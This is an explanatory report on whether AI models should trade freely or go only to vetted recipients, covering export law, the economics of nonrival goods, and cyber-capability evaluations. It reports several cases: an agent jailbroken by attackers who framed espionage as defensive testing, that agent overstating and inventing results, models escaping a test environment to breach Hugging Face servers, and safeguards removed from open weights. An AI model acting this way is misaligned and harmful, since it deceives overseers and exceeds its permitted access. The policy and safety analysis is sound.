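# Free trade in AI models and controls on who receives them

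## What is traded when a nation acquires an AI model?

AI models are computer programs that answer questions, write text and software, analyse images and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. A small number of companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models, so most countries that want one have to get it from abroad. The debate is over whether nations should be free to buy, sell and give away models, or whether the makers of dangerous models and their governments should decide who may have them. Governments have had the same argument over weapons, computers and encryption. Models are hard to compare with those goods because the buyer may receive either a file or only a connection to somebody else's computers, and the seller's power over the buyer differs greatly between the two.

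### The file and the computers that run it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a US export rule that the Commerce Department has since rescinded, describes how developers make a model. They first design an architecture, which is a set of mathematical operations and the arrangement in which the program performs them. At this stage the program's output is largely meaningless. Developers then train the program by feeding it large amounts of data while an optimisation algorithm evaluates the output and adjusts a great many numerical parameters, called weights, that determine how heavily each operation counts in the result. By the end of training, the weights hold what the model has learned.

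The weights are the valuable part of an AI model. Basic architectures and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, an outsider can usually work them out with less effort than it takes to train new weights. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, studied how to protect weights from theft and found that a thief would otherwise need only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes weights and architecture together as "the entire, functioning model". Somebody who copies a model can run it with suitable chips and electricity, whereas building a jet engine from stolen drawings takes a factory, special alloys and years of practice. The new holder can also retrain the model for other purposes and run it without anyone monitoring its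 use.

A model's weights file leaves out the skill needed to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the weights, which a company can isolate as a single digital object, from the techniques and design know-how behind them, which are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. The weights reveal some of these techniques but not all, and the techniques improve quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months. A country that obtains a weights file therefore has a working product that will become outdated, and it may be little closer to building a successor.

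### Four routes across a border

A company that keeps its weights secret can still place a copy abroad under licence, either in a data centre it runs for foreign customers or on a customer's own machines. The contract limits what the customer may do with the model and says when the right to use it ends. The maker's control also depends on who runs the machines. It can delete the file from hardware that its own staff run. If the customer runs the hardware, the maker can demand deletion and sue, but it will struggle to prove that no second copy exists. Both arrangements also carry a risk from the host government. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute that mapped American opinion on AI exports in late 2024, reported a worry that physical access would make it easier for a host state to steal weights, and that the state might even seize the data centre.

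The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download. Users can then run the model on their own computers, adapt it to particular tasks and build it into their products, subject to a licence (Shivam, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, 2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers have become important suppliers of such models. The training data, the code that prepared it and the training code usually stay private, so "open-weight" does not mean "open source" (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The licence still binds users who respect it or whom a court can reach, but publication ends the maker's practical control, because removing the file from a website does not remove the copies already downloaded. RAND concludes that guarding any particular copy has no security value once the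 model is public.

Hosted access means using a model over the internet while the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends a question or an instruction and receives an answer, but never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. Of all the routes, this one leaves the most control with the seller, who can record what customers ask, refuse certain requests and close accounts. It is also the easiest to reverse. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, withdrew two models from every user worldwide after a US government order against access by foreign nationals. After a withdrawal, customers still keep the answers they have already received, including any code or analysis.

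A model's abilities can also cross a border without the owner's consent. The direct way is to steal the weights. By 2024 RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked beyond recovery. It cited press reports about a model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Unlike stealing a machine, copying a file leaves the owner with the original, so the owner may not notice the theft. The thief can do everything a licensed holder could, without being bound by a contract, and the owner cannot get the copy back.

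The indirect way is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. A group of users sends a hosted model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. That model acquires some of the original's abilities without its weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has repeatedly said that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have done this to its models. A distiller needs more than a thief does, because it must supply its own chips, engineers and a model to train. The resulting model is entirely its own to run. Once the provider notices the accounts, it can block them to stop further extraction, but the distiller keeps the answers it has already collected.

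### The vocabulary of export control

Export control laws require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations cover most commercial items with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces these regulations. Their definition of an export, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Export*, includes any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad counts as an export.

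American law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. For example, a company can make a deemed export by letting an engineer on a temporary visa open controlled source code in its California office. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to model weights probably counts as such a release. Answering a user's questions probably does not, though this is unsettled.

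A licence is permission to export an item. An official reviewing an application wants to know who abroad will finally receive and use the item (the end user) and what that person intends to do with it (the end use). A freight company or other middleman is not the end user, according to the glossary of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock (UALR). Some American controls depend almost entirely on these two facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) collects restrictions including those on exports for military intelligence, certain nuclear purposes and supercomputers. The bureau can also send a single company an is-informed letter, a notice that it now needs a licence for a named item. The June 2026 order to Anthropic took that form.

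Any licensing system is vulnerable to diversion, in which an approved recipient passes a good to one the government did not approve. In its 2025 framework, the bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy advanced chips. It judged the danger greater for model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. As one remedy, it let chip buyers in a group of trusted countries avoid the licence requirement if, among other things, they certified that they would not pass the chips to companies headquartered outside the group.

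The American export regulations do not cover "published" software and technology, so the 2025 control on weights did not apply to published open-weight models, as the National Law Review explains. It could apply to a model that a developer had built by adding a great deal of further training to a published one. The exemption has roots in the constitutional protection of free access to information. Under it, a developer who needed a licence to send weights to one data centre abroad would have needed none to publish the same weights for the whole world. China's draft export rules of October 2026 would also leave out technology already in the public domain, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

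A recipient control is a rule that makes a transfer depend on who will receive the model and what they will do with it. Governments impose such rules through licences, and a company can impose one by selling only to customers it has vetted. A safety standard that every model must meet before anyone may buy it is not a recipient control, and neither is a tax on all foreign sales. The 2025 framework was a recipient control under which officials were to weigh the sensitivity of the destination, the performance of the model and the security measures the recipient had agreed to.

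### Aircraft, chips, access and files

Legislators designed export controls mainly for physical objects, which have several properties that make the controls easier for a government to enforce. A file of model weights has almost none of these properties.

| | Cost of one more unit | Visibility in transit | Need for spare parts or service | Possibility of recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | Very high; a factory must build it | High; it is large, and its shipment generates paperwork | Constant; parts, maintenance and software updates | Seldom by retrieval, but a seller who withholds parts can ground it in time |
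| AI chip | Substantial; a specialised plant must make it | Moderate; there is paperwork, but a chip is small enough to smuggle | Modest; power, cooling and supporting software | Only with the holder's cooperation or by seizure |
| Hosted access | The computing power behind each answer | No shipment, though the provider can see accounts and requests | Total; it works only while the provider runs it | Immediate for future use, impossible for answers already given |
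| Weights file | Almost nothing | Very low once the file has left the owner's network | None for the file, though running it takes chips and power | None once a copy is outside the owner's control |

Physical goods are easier to track in transit than AI models. A carrier that takes an aircraft part or a box of chips issues a bill of lading, which is both contract and receipt, and exporters file shipment data with American customs through an electronic system that operates at every port; the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* describes both. A file sent over the internet has no carrier and passes through no port. CEPA, a Washington policy institute, observed in 2024 that export controls had not kept Western chips out of Russian missiles, and asked how the United States could then restrict the movement of software. The best chance of noticing a transfer is probably inside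 the owner's network, before it begins. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expects that size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent.

A nation that acquires a weights file needs physical chips to run it, whether owned or rented. It may therefore no longer depend on the model's maker but still depend on a chip supplier or a foreign data centre. American officials have started to treat rented computing power more like a shipment. The bureau used to advise that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its regulations, but in November 2026 it made a significant exception for remote use of advanced AI chips, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports. The same rule removed the specific control on model weights that the 2025 framework had introduced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

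### The two positions

Supporters of free trade in AI models think nations, companies and individuals should be able to buy, sell and give away models much as they do other software. They believe that wide access spreads the benefits of AI and that restrictions mostly drive customers to rival suppliers.

Supporters of control argue that the makers of dangerous models, and their governments, should decide who receives them. They think some recipients would use such models for weapons, cyberattacks or repression, and that the decision has to come before the transfer because nobody can take a copy back.

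Many people hold views between free trade and strict control. Among those who shape American policy, the Carnegie Endowment found a camp that favours control, a camp that favours diffusion (rapid export, so that American technology takes root in foreign markets) and a middle group that would trade access for political or technological concessions. The diffusion camp overlaps with free traders, but its aim is American advantage, and some of its members accept limited controls on hardware. The camps often differ on timing. People who think transformative AI is a few years off tend to value a short delay for a rival more than people who expect decades of gradual adoption. Positions also depend on what is being sold. Someone can support controls on chips but oppose them on software, or support restricting weights while leaving hosted access open, as the 2025 framework did.

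## Why let AI models go wherever nations want them?

Free traders start from the view that two parties who agree to a sale both expect to gain by it, so a government needs a good reason to stop them. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Kristian Stout, 2026) applied that view to AI in July 2026, days after the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model roughly as good as the best American models of a few months earlier. Stout, who writes on technology law and economics, wants governments to preserve a mix of open and proprietary models and to abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims. He would leave most policing of misuse to the companies that run models for customers.

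### The waste in turning away a willing user

Any number of people can use copies of a model file without leaving less for anyone else. Economists call such a good nonrival. Its marginal cost, the cost of making one more copy, is close to zero. If a government refuses an order for a fighter aircraft, another buyer can have that aircraft, but if it refuses a copy of an existing model, the would-be user loses the benefit and no more copies become available to anyone else.

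The argument applies to the model file and much less to the computers that run it. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity, Scientific American reported. The company still planned to publish the weights by 27 July so that other organisations could run the model on their own machines.

For example, three countries might value a model at 100, 40 and 10, when an extra copy costs nothing to make. If the seller must set one price for everybody, it can charge 100 and sell one copy, charge 40 and earn 80 from two, or charge 10 and earn 30 from three. It earns most by charging 100, so the second and third countries go without, and the 50 of value they would have gained from the model is lost.

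Suppose instead that the seller can charge each country what the model is worth to it. The seller earns 150 and all three countries get the model. No value is lost, but the seller keeps the whole gain, so a buyer with any bargaining power would hold out for a lower price.

The seller can charge countries different prices only while they cannot trade the model with one another. If the third country can resell its copy without anyone tracing it, it can buy the model for 10 and offer it to the first country for far less than 100. The price everywhere then falls towards 10, and the seller's revenue falls towards 30. In this example, the seller also has to pay 120 to develop the model before it has anything to sell.

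| How the model reaches buyers | Countries that get it | Value to users | Seller's revenue | Seller's result after the cost of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price of 100 | First only | 100 | 100 | Loss of 20 |
| A separate price for each | All three | 150 | 150 | Profit of 30 |
| Untraceable resale | All three | 150 | Towards 30 | Loss approaching 90 |
| Free publication | All three | 150 | 0 | Loss of 120 |

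The model is worth making because it costs 120 and brings users 150, but the company can recover its cost only by charging separate prices. Once the model exists, free copying gives users the full 150 without their paying anything. However, a company that expects free copying will not spend the 120, so the model will not be made. Free copying therefore increases the gain from trade in existing models but threatens the income that would fund new ones.

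On these figures, the seller can afford to be generous to poor buyers. It could give the third country its copy for free and still collect 140 from the other two. It would lose money only if the free copy reached those two countries.

### What buyers get from an open market

Competition between models should bring prices down. Stout reads K3 as a sign that parts of the model business are becoming a commodity, a product that buyers choose mainly on price because rival versions hardly differ. He accepts the technology analyst Ben Thompson's argument that buyers should compare the cost of finishing a task. Companies charge for models by the token, a fragment of text, and one model may need many more tokens than another for the same job. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who is now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, tried K3, found it "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to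 run (post reproduced in full by the X user onusoz, 2026). A model that is free to download may save a customer less than it appears to, but it still limits what other companies can charge.

Stout also thinks a ban on open models would give a few American companies a legally protected market. They would then have a strong reason to lobby to keep it.

Buyers also know things about their own needs that a foreign licensing officer does not. From the New World, a website that attacked the American diffusion framework in early 2025, argued that models improve through trial and error in the places where people use them. Engineers in California cannot do that work properly without information from Nairobi, Jakarta or Bogotá. A supplier who sells directly in those cities learns which languages and local facts its model gets wrong, and what customers can pay. The framework put Kenya, Indonesia and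 Colombia in a middle tier of countries, along with Portugal, Switzerland and Israel, where a supplier needed a licence to send leading closed models or advanced chips. The argument is strong when the user bears the results of a bad choice, but weaker when somebody else does.

Countries that cannot train their own models have the most to gain from free trade in AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that training GPT-4, a model from 2023, cost more than 100 million dollars. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the resources to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to rely entirely on proprietary ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages, laws and public services.

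From the New World also argues from scale. When most of the cost comes before the first sale, each additional market reduces every customer's share. But an equal split fails in the three-country example. Each country would owe 40 of the 120, and the third, which values the model at 10, would decline. The other two would then owe 60 each, which is too much for the second. The first would be left with a bill of 120 for something it values at 100. A larger market helps pay for the model only if richer customers pay more than poorer ones, or if the seller has another source of income.

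### Defensive tools

Models can find weaknesses in software, detect fraudulent messages and read computer activity logs. Stout argues that defenders need AI everywhere if attackers can get it anywhere, and that a $200-a-month subscription to a frontier model cannot protect billions of devices. A small open model can run on the device itself, and the device's owner can inspect the model. He points out that DARPA, the American military's research agency, open-sourced the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in automated cyber defence.

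Truth on the Market's *You Can't Export-Control the Future* broadens the argument by comparing AI with malware, which governments have never been able to contain. Societies live with malware by patching software, monitoring networks and stopping fraud, and on this view they will have to live with powerful models in much the same way.

The evidence for the defensive benefit is still thin, partly because companies have mostly demonstrated offence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Stout himself complains that the public heard far less about whether the same models could build a system able to withstand such an attack. Attackers and defenders also get an open model on the same terms, so the benefit depends on defenders putting it to use faster.

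### Influence for the exporter

The remaining argument is that exporting models serves the interests of the seller's government. A country whose models others build on may gain customers for its chips and cloud services, a say in technical standards, and a generation of foreign engineers trained on its tools. From the New World predicts that such ties will survive changes of government because they hold between companies, universities and individuals. It also predicts that American suppliers would keep their customers' systems up to date and free of Chinese backdoors (hidden ways in).

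China's open models make the argument urgent. Just Security reports that they made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, and that developers have derived more than 200,000 models from Alibaba's Qwen family. It concedes that downloads do not translate directly into products or revenue. A download counts the same whether it comes from a ministry that runs its tax system on the model or a student who tries it once, so the figures are better evidence of developers' interest than of national influence.

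The United States turned the influence argument into policy with the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered on 23 July 2025. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), the program aims to extend American leadership and "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". Groups of companies assemble a complete package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications, and the government helps them sell it abroad. That help can include loans, loan guarantees, equity investment, political risk insurance and feasibility studies. Every package must still comply with American export controls.

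The Commerce Department took applications from April to June 2026 under published rules (Federal Register, 2026). The rules favour packages whose hardware is at least 51 percent American by value. Americans must also generally own and control at least 51 percent of the company that owns the model. If the model's weights are open, this requirement can instead be met by a company that adapts and supports it. The department excludes open-weight models from developers in China and other "countries of concern". In exceptional cases, a foreign company may provide the main hardware or the model, but only in a package for its own country.

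Industry groups submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia and renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, with SI standing for "Super Intelligence". According to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026), American commercial diplomats will present the packages to foreign buyers as a menu, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. The department set 30 November as the opening date for a second route, which lets companies seek support for a single deal without offering all five layers. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American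 CEOs Selected* reports that 19 companies lead the 33 groups and that selection does not bring an export contract. It is therefore too early to tell whether the programme has won customers who would otherwise have bought Chinese systems.

In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy, and they feared that it would instead approve deals that companies would have made anyway. The April rules partly address this concern, since they favour proposals where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But 19 large companies already have plenty of business abroad, and the department will find it hard to prove that its support made the difference in any one sale.

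Export promotion is also a narrower policy than free trade. A free trader would let a ministry in Jakarta combine American chips with a Chinese model if that suited it best, but the programme does not offer that combination. The American government also still restricts exports while promoting them. In the same month as the consortia, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) announced a deal to send tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips to Qatar. Days before that deal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) had imposed new licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely places for diversion. The government therefore chooses which countries to supply, and the influence argument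 gives it a reason to supply more of them.

### Who pays for the next model?

Dean Ball's complaint about open-weight models is essentially about the loss in the bottom row of the example. In his post of 17 July 2026 he called them "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI down by deterring companies from investing in data centres and chips. He predicted that relying on open models would probably end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public utility. He wrote that while he was in government, self-described accelerationists had lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups would train models there at a subsidy and then give them away.

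Ball works for OpenAI, which sells access to closed models and would benefit if customers and officials agreed with him. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, which calls open models the economic weak point of the frontier companies, notes that he personally supports open models. He also praised K3, which he might not have done if he were intent on protecting OpenAI's sales.

Stout replies that a good can be free to everyone without the state supplying it. Open-source software is the usual example. Linux, a free operating system, does much of what Windows and macOS do, and it became the basis of Android and much of the cloud-computing industry. Companies paid for work on Linux because they earned their money from related products and services. A company that sells cloud services, for example, gains when the software its customers run on them is free. Stout expects the same with AI, where profits would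 move to data, distribution, applications and fitting models into businesses.

He then presents Ball with a dilemma. If customers keep paying for the best models, free ones pose little threat to investment. If customers switch, they have decided that the best models are not worth the extra money, and a market is supposed to respond to such decisions.

The comparison with Linux only partly supports Stout's argument. Many contributors can each add a little to an operating system at their own pace, but a company has to pay for a training run in one large sum. It can recover that money from cloud services or applications only if it keeps a good share of those sales, and once the weights are public, a rival that paid nothing for the training can sell the same services.

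The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a free model arrives some months after the frontier model and provides most of the same value. Suppose it gives each of the three countries 80 percent. The frontier developer can then charge them at most 20, 8 and 2 for the difference, or 30 in total, plus whatever it earned during its head start. If the free model's makers built it independently, Stout is right, because the countries would have had most of the value anyway and spending 120 to add 30 is a poor investment. If they could build it only by training on the frontier model's answers, Ball is right, because customers save money by switching to the free model, but the frontier developer then stops investing and there is no new frontier model from which to train the next free one.

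So the dispute depends on how much the makers of open models rely on the companies they follow. The evidence on K3 is awkward for both men. Ball did not think that distillation could explain the model's performance, which weakens his own argument about investment. Stout reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. If Kratsios is right, K3 owed part of its quality to Anthropic, which was paid only for the accounts.

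What Ball calls communism is also one of the textbook answers to the example. A government could pay the 120 out of taxes and publish the file, and all three countries would use it. The example's figures give no reason to reject this. Ball objects to the state having such a role at all, and Stout thinks private companies with other things to sell will make it unnecessary.

### The charge of dumping

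Some American critics see free Chinese models as a trade offensive. Ball attributes Beijing's tolerance of open releases partly to "the normal Chinese strategy of aggressive exports", though he thinks China's shortage of computing power for serving customers also matters. After Kratsios spoke, Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions and said that releasing a model openly does not excuse taking American intellectual property. Stout takes the charge to be theft and dumping. He describes dumping as a state-backed rival selling a product below cost to damage another country's industry.

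He answers that a dumping claim about free models is nearly self-defeating. A company that sells at a loss to ruin its competitors normally needs to recoup the loss by raising prices after they have gone. Moonshot could not do that with K3 once it had released the weights, because anyone with a copy could keep using it or offer it to others, and nobody would pay a high price for the same file. Ball's more innocent explanation for the zero price is that Chinese companies know very few people would pay for Chinese models that are behind the frontier.

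The answer works well for the published model but is weaker for its successors. A laboratory could give away one generation, wait for rivals to cut their investment, and sell the next generation only as hosted access. A government that was buying influence might not need to recover the money. The answer also conflicts with another part of the free-trade case. Just Security predicts that the country whose models become the world's building blocks will "collect the commercial returns". If so, China has a way to recoup its spending, even if most of the returns go to its cloud and chip companies and little goes to Moonshot.

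Courts use recoupment to judge predatory pricing under competition law, but trade law on dumping does not require it. A complainant has to show that the export price is below the price in the exporter's home market, or below the cost of production, and that the imports injure a domestic industry. A free model is also free in China, so its export price is not below its home price. Whether it is priced below cost depends on how one treats a nonrival good. A price of zero matches the cost of one more copy, but there is no natural way to divide the cost of training among an unknown number of copies. An antidumping duty, the usual remedy, would also be hard to apply, because customs officers collect it when goods enter the country, and a download has no invoice or port of entry.

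Stout thinks the complaint could be valid, but he wants anyone who makes it to produce evidence of underpricing and injury, as a steel company would have to. Ball expects the administration to do something easier and have agencies issue vague warnings about Chinese models until banks and other regulated companies stay away. He says the warnings "needn't be that well justified". Stout calls this protectionism without the burden of proof.

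### Harm to people outside the sale

The sums so far include only the gains to the seller and the three countries. Suppose the third country's copy carries a one percent chance of an accident or attack that costs other people 2,000. The expected harm is 20, twice what the copy is worth to that country. Buyer and seller would still agree to the deal, since neither pays for the harm. The free-trade case must therefore assume that such harm is small or that somebody can deal with it better at some point other than the sale.

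Ball was hostile to open weights, but he thought the first half of the assumption was roughly true of K3. He wrote that models as capable as K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice, and that he might accept their release. He expected that to change as models improve.

Stout relies on the second half. He regards the companies that provide access to models as the "least-cost avoiders" of misuse, a term in the economics of law for those who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. They see who opens an account, how the customer pays and what the customer asks. Anthropic, for example, traced more than 16 million exchanges to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that three Chinese laboratories had used. He argues that if governments restricted open models and tolerated careless security at the American companies, they would be protecting those companies from the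 consequences of their own failures. But a provider can monitor only the models it hosts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately has no provider, so Stout's preferred safeguard does not cover the models whose free circulation he defends. The targets of misuse would then have to defend themselves, which will work better against a fraudulent email than against a biological weapon.

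Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues that people would get around export controls, and that the controls would hamper American developers and do little about misuse at home. It proposes that developers, overseen by an independent body, assess each model's marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with existing tools. Most models would remain open to everyone, but one that could help someone design a biological weapon might go only to vetted researchers. The proposal is meant to replace rules about who the user is, but it would still restrict who receives the most dangerous models.

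## Why should it matter who receives a model?

Supporters of recipient controls argue that selling a model can harm people who take no part in the sale. Economists call such harm an externality. In the earlier example, the buyer and seller could ignore a one percent chance of 2,000 in harm to others. Supporters add that the one percent is only an average, and that a few recipients are probably far more dangerous than the rest.

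### From an average risk to a particular buyer

Suppose ten buyers each value a model at 10, and an extra copy still costs nothing. Nine are honest and fairly careful, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing the harm of 2,000. The tenth has a 10 percent chance, because it either means harm or guards its copy so badly that thieves could easily take it. The average chance is still about one percent, but the expected harm to other people is 2 from each careful buyer and 200 from the dangerous one.

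| Rule | Value to buyers | Expected harm to others | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell to all ten | 100 | 218 | Loss of 118 |
| Sell to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse only the dangerous buyer | 90 | 18 | Gain of 72 |

Refusing one buyer keeps most of the benefit and removes most of the harm. A tax on every sale would do worse, because it would have to be about 22 to cover the average harm, and nobody would pay that for a model worth 10. A safety standard for the model would reduce accidents, but it would treat all ten buyers alike.

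Governments often deal with externalities by making whoever causes the harm pay for it afterwards. That works on a company with assets and an address, but a terrorist group could not pay and expects to stay hidden. In November 2026, intruders breached the online system through which Canada issues export permits. The government blamed attackers with AI-enabled tools but did not identify them, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Victims cannot sue attackers they cannot identify, so supporters of control want recipients checked before a model is transferred.

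Real screeners make mistakes. If an official lets the dangerous buyer through 38 percent of the time, the expected gain of 72 disappears. If the official also wrongly refuses three of the nine careful buyers, the gain disappears at 25 percent. The argument for screening therefore holds only if someone can recognise dangerous buyers and if refusing them prevents harm they could not have caused with some other tool.

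### Terrorists and rival governments

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies the logic of nuclear nonproliferation to AI. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, a research group; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. It proposes that technologies with both civilian and military uses should spread widely if they favour defenders, and that governments should limit their spread if they favour attackers and could cause a catastrophe. It treats technologies that favour attackers but do only local damage as debatable.

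They think AI favours attackers in biology and in attacks on power and water systems. An engineered germ multiplies by itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. Operators of power and water systems may leave known software flaws open for years, because they cannot interrupt the service or because the software's maker has closed. The three concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. They recall Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, despite limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. They fear that a similar group guided by a capable model could do much more damage.

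Hendrycks and his co-authors want different policies for terrorists and for rival powers. A government can deter a rival state because it has a lot to lose. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might let one of them dominate the rest. Terrorists are less predictable, so governments have to deny them the means to attack. That involves tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and having providers check who their customers are and block dangerous requests.

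This distinction leads them to propose protecting weights against well-funded terrorist groups and against employees who might leak a model on principle, but not against the most capable intelligence services. Keeping those services out could take years and would mean removing the Chinese nationals who, they report, make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They think publishing weights that could help build weapons of mass destruction could be far worse than a superpower stealing them, because publication gives everyone the model. They therefore suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. Real virologists could still use such models through a provider that had verified who they were.

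Controls against terrorists work only if almost every supplier takes part, because a terrorist group needs only one source. They place little burden on ordinary buyers, since few people need expert help with pathogens. Governments that distrust each other may also agree on them. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States cooperated with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of self-preservation. Controls against a rival state, by contrast, deny a useful product to its hospitals and factories as well as its army. The rival will not cooperate, and it has the money and engineers to build a substitute. Someone can therefore support keeping virology models from terrorists and still want to sell China all other models.

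Whether AI favours attackers is debatable. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) draws on the political scientist Rebecca Slayton, who argued that the balance between attack and defence depends on what it costs each side to build and run a skilled organisation. Well-funded defenders may gain from AI while poorly funded ones fall behind. In July 2025, for example, a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and Google warned of it in time for a repair. A small water company with old equipment may be unable to install such a repair.

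### What attackers have done with models

In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, which it labelled GTG-1002 and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators had connected Anthropic's coding agent to a set of mostly open-source hacking tools and got it to cooperate by presenting the work as defensive security testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent then did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. It looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and invented results, so people had to check its work.

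The GTG-1002 campaign supports the claim that models can help an attacker, but it also shows how hard it is to control who receives them. The attackers were customers who got hosted access by lying about their purpose, even though Anthropic monitored its models and had strong reasons to refuse them. Because the access was hosted, Anthropic could at least observe the attackers and close their accounts. Information about the campaign comes mainly from Anthropic, which both sells the model and investigated its misuse.

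The best public evaluation of an open-weight model's hacking ability is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), government bodies that test advanced models, published it on 23 July, before Moonshot released K3's weights. One of the tests was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack on each. K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe result, which lets an attacker run any command on the target. The most capable closed models achieved it on an average of 20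 of the 41 tasks.

In the other test, each model attacked a simulated company network with about twenty machines. The complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

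The institutes call the results preliminary and could run only a small selection of tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores. The simulated network was built with a route for the attacker and had no defenders. Models started with access to the network and were not penalized for setting off alarms. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the completed run does not show how reliably K3 could attack real companies. With only ten attempts, one success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent.

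For a criminal, the practical difference between a monitored closed model and a downloaded K3 may be smaller than the gap in their scores. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards also allowed help with developing exploits. Even when a model is well guarded, anyone who holds its weights can remove the safeguards.

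Closed models have since improved a great deal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on a simulated network with much stronger defences and no way in left on purpose. Two OpenAI models, again with their safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost of a successful run with GPT-6.2 Astra at $168. The network again had no human defenders, some of its Windows protections were off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

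GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities matter for recipient controls even while its developer keeps the weights private. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are only six or seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that is right, comparable abilities may soon reach people to whom no provider can deny access.

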